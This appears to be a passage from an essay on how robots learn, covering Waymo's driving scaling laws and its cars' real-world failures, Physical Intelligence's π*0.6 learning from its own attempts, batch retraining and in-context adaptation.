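Companies have been recording driving on a large scale for over a decade, and a car has far fewer movements to control than a hand. In June 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, published *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, which used 500,000 hours of driving, about as many hours as GEN-1's dataset. The models predicted how road users, including Waymo's own car, would move, and the models' error fell as a power law of the computing power used in training.

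The best model size and the best amount of driving data both grew as powers of compute, with the exponent for model size about 1.5 times the exponent for data. If compute grows with parameters times data, a hundredfold increase should go toward a model about 16 times as large, trained on about 6 times as much driving data. For the same increase, the Chinchilla team recommended making both the model and the dataset 10 times as large.

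Waymo also ran closed-loop tests, in which the model drives in a simulator and each move changes the situation it faces next. Results improved with scale there too, so compounding errors didn't cancel the gains in prediction. However, these are Waymo's own measurements, made in simulation.

On real roads, Waymo supplements what its models have learned. Its cars carry detailed maps, separate software checks planned movements before the car makes them, and the car can request advice from a person when its software's confidence is low. Engineers test new versions in simulation. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 world model, that can generate scenes as unlikely as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

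Recordings of ordinary driving alone would include too few of the worst accidents for a model to learn much about them. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 500,000 hours of driving covers 12.5 million miles. Traffic in the United States kills about 1.26 people per 100 million miles, so a dataset that size would have only about a one-in-seven chance of containing even one death.

Waymo's own analysis found that its cars had about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles up to September 2025. But the cars still failed in some unusual situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported new violations after an earlier fix. Later that month a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. The cars were designed to treat a dark light as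 a four-way stop, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a person, and the widespread outage led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed and cars stopped in the street.

When an interviewer in the Sequoia Capital conversation pointed out that newer driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and correct it after each failure on the road. He would rather have the agent build its own model of the world and correct it as it goes. His point about engineers is fair for driving today, since the cars do benefit from experience but people decide what to change. I would expect half a million hours to cover even less of what a household robot needs to do, since it has to cook, clean and fold, though most of its mistakes would do less harm than a car's.

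### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence made part of that process automatic with π*0.6, a VLA it published in November 2025. The method has five steps:

1. The company trains the model on demonstrations of a task.
2. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns to estimate, from the camera images, how many steps remain until the task is done. Failures count as a very large number.
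4. Software uses these estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. Human corrections always count as good.
5. The company trains the model on all the recordings with their labels, then asks it for good actions when it works.

Suppose the second network estimates that a half-folded shirt needs 300 more steps. The robot makes 50 movements, and the estimate falls to 200. Then

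advantage = 300 − 200 − 50 = +50,

so those movements saved 50 steps and get a good label. If the estimate had fallen only to 280, the advantage would be −30. The robot can thus learn which part of a long attempt went wrong, even though the person marked only the final result.

The company reports, from its own measurements, that this more than doubled the number of jobs finished per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. It also reports that one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and a third assembled the kind of boxes a real factory uses.

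π*0.6 learned from experience, but in batches. The robot's weights stayed fixed while it worked, and the company collected recordings, retrained the model and sent back a new version. Each round even restarted from the pretrained model instead of the previous version, to stop the model from drifting.

Zhang and Deng find the same pattern across the field in 2026. With practice on real robots, a policy can outperform its demonstrators on a single task within hours. Some developers now stream recordings from a fleet of robots and send out an improved model within hours. Between updates, every robot's weights stay fixed, even when its loads get heavier or its parts wear. People also choose what the robots attempt next, decide when to retrain, and check that the new version is better.

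In the written version of his talk, posted under the name jimchris (2026), Jin gives several reasons why reinforcement learning of this kind won't produce a general robot. Somebody has to define success for each task, failed attempts can break things, and training on one task can worsen performance on another. A company that has to train again for every customer also can't grow quickly. These objections apply quite well to π*0.6, which was trained separately for each task, but less well to π0.7, which learned several tasks from recordings of such single-task models without practice of its own.

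Developers have good reasons to retrain in batches. They can test a new version before releasing it, and replaying a small amount of old data prevents most forgetting, according to Zhang and Deng. Sutton believes that forgetting is curable, and points to continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. But they designed it for a different problem, the gradual loss of the ability to learn. When ordinary networks learned one image-sorting task after another, their accuracy fell from 89 per cent on early tasks to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. The algorithm kept the network able to learn by resetting a few little-used units at a time. A network that can still learn may not remember earlier tasks, however, and the networks in the experiment were far smaller than a modern robot model.

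### Adapting without changing the weights

Defenders of pretraining may also argue that a robot can learn without changing its weights. A model trained on enough kinds of house can open one cupboard and use the result to handle the rest. It adapts from context, meaning its recent observations and actions. Silver and Sutton accept this as learning, and write in a footnote that a system may adapt by any means, including in context. Sutton sounds stricter in his interviews, where he treats fixed weights as proof that a model doesn't learn.

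Some of the evidence for this reply is good. GEN-1.5 attempted new tasks after one demonstration of a few seconds, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of most of the games in ARC-AGI-3, both with fixed weights. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that a whole system can keep learning even if the model inside it does not. Shafiullah describes an example, a robot memory called DynaMem. It keeps a map of where things are and updates the map when they move, so the robot can find an umbrella that someone has moved without retraining.

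Zhang and Deng also report that Astra, a general model with no special robot training, can control a robot by writing programs for it. It ranked first among public policies on one comparison, with a success rate of only about 22 per cent. Using a VLA for familiar movements roughly doubled that rate in some cases. But each call to Astra takes tens of seconds, which is too slow to catch a slipping cup.

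A robot's context window also has limited space. If a camera image takes 256 tokens, as in one version of the VLM behind π0, and the robot keeps one image a second, a million-token context fills up in 65 minutes. The robot then has to discard or summarise images. Notes can record that the left drawer sticks, or store a program that worked. Zhang and Deng report that libraries of checked routines have raised progress on real robots several-fold. Notes seem less able to capture the feel of a stiff jar lid, or the small adjustments a pianist makes after a month of practice.

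A model can probably use its context to handle changes that combine things it already knows, but it may need to update its weights to learn a really new physical skill. Nobody has published an experiment that gives two copies of a pretrained robot the same few months of work and lets only one update its weights. That comparison would show which changes context can handle and which need new weights.
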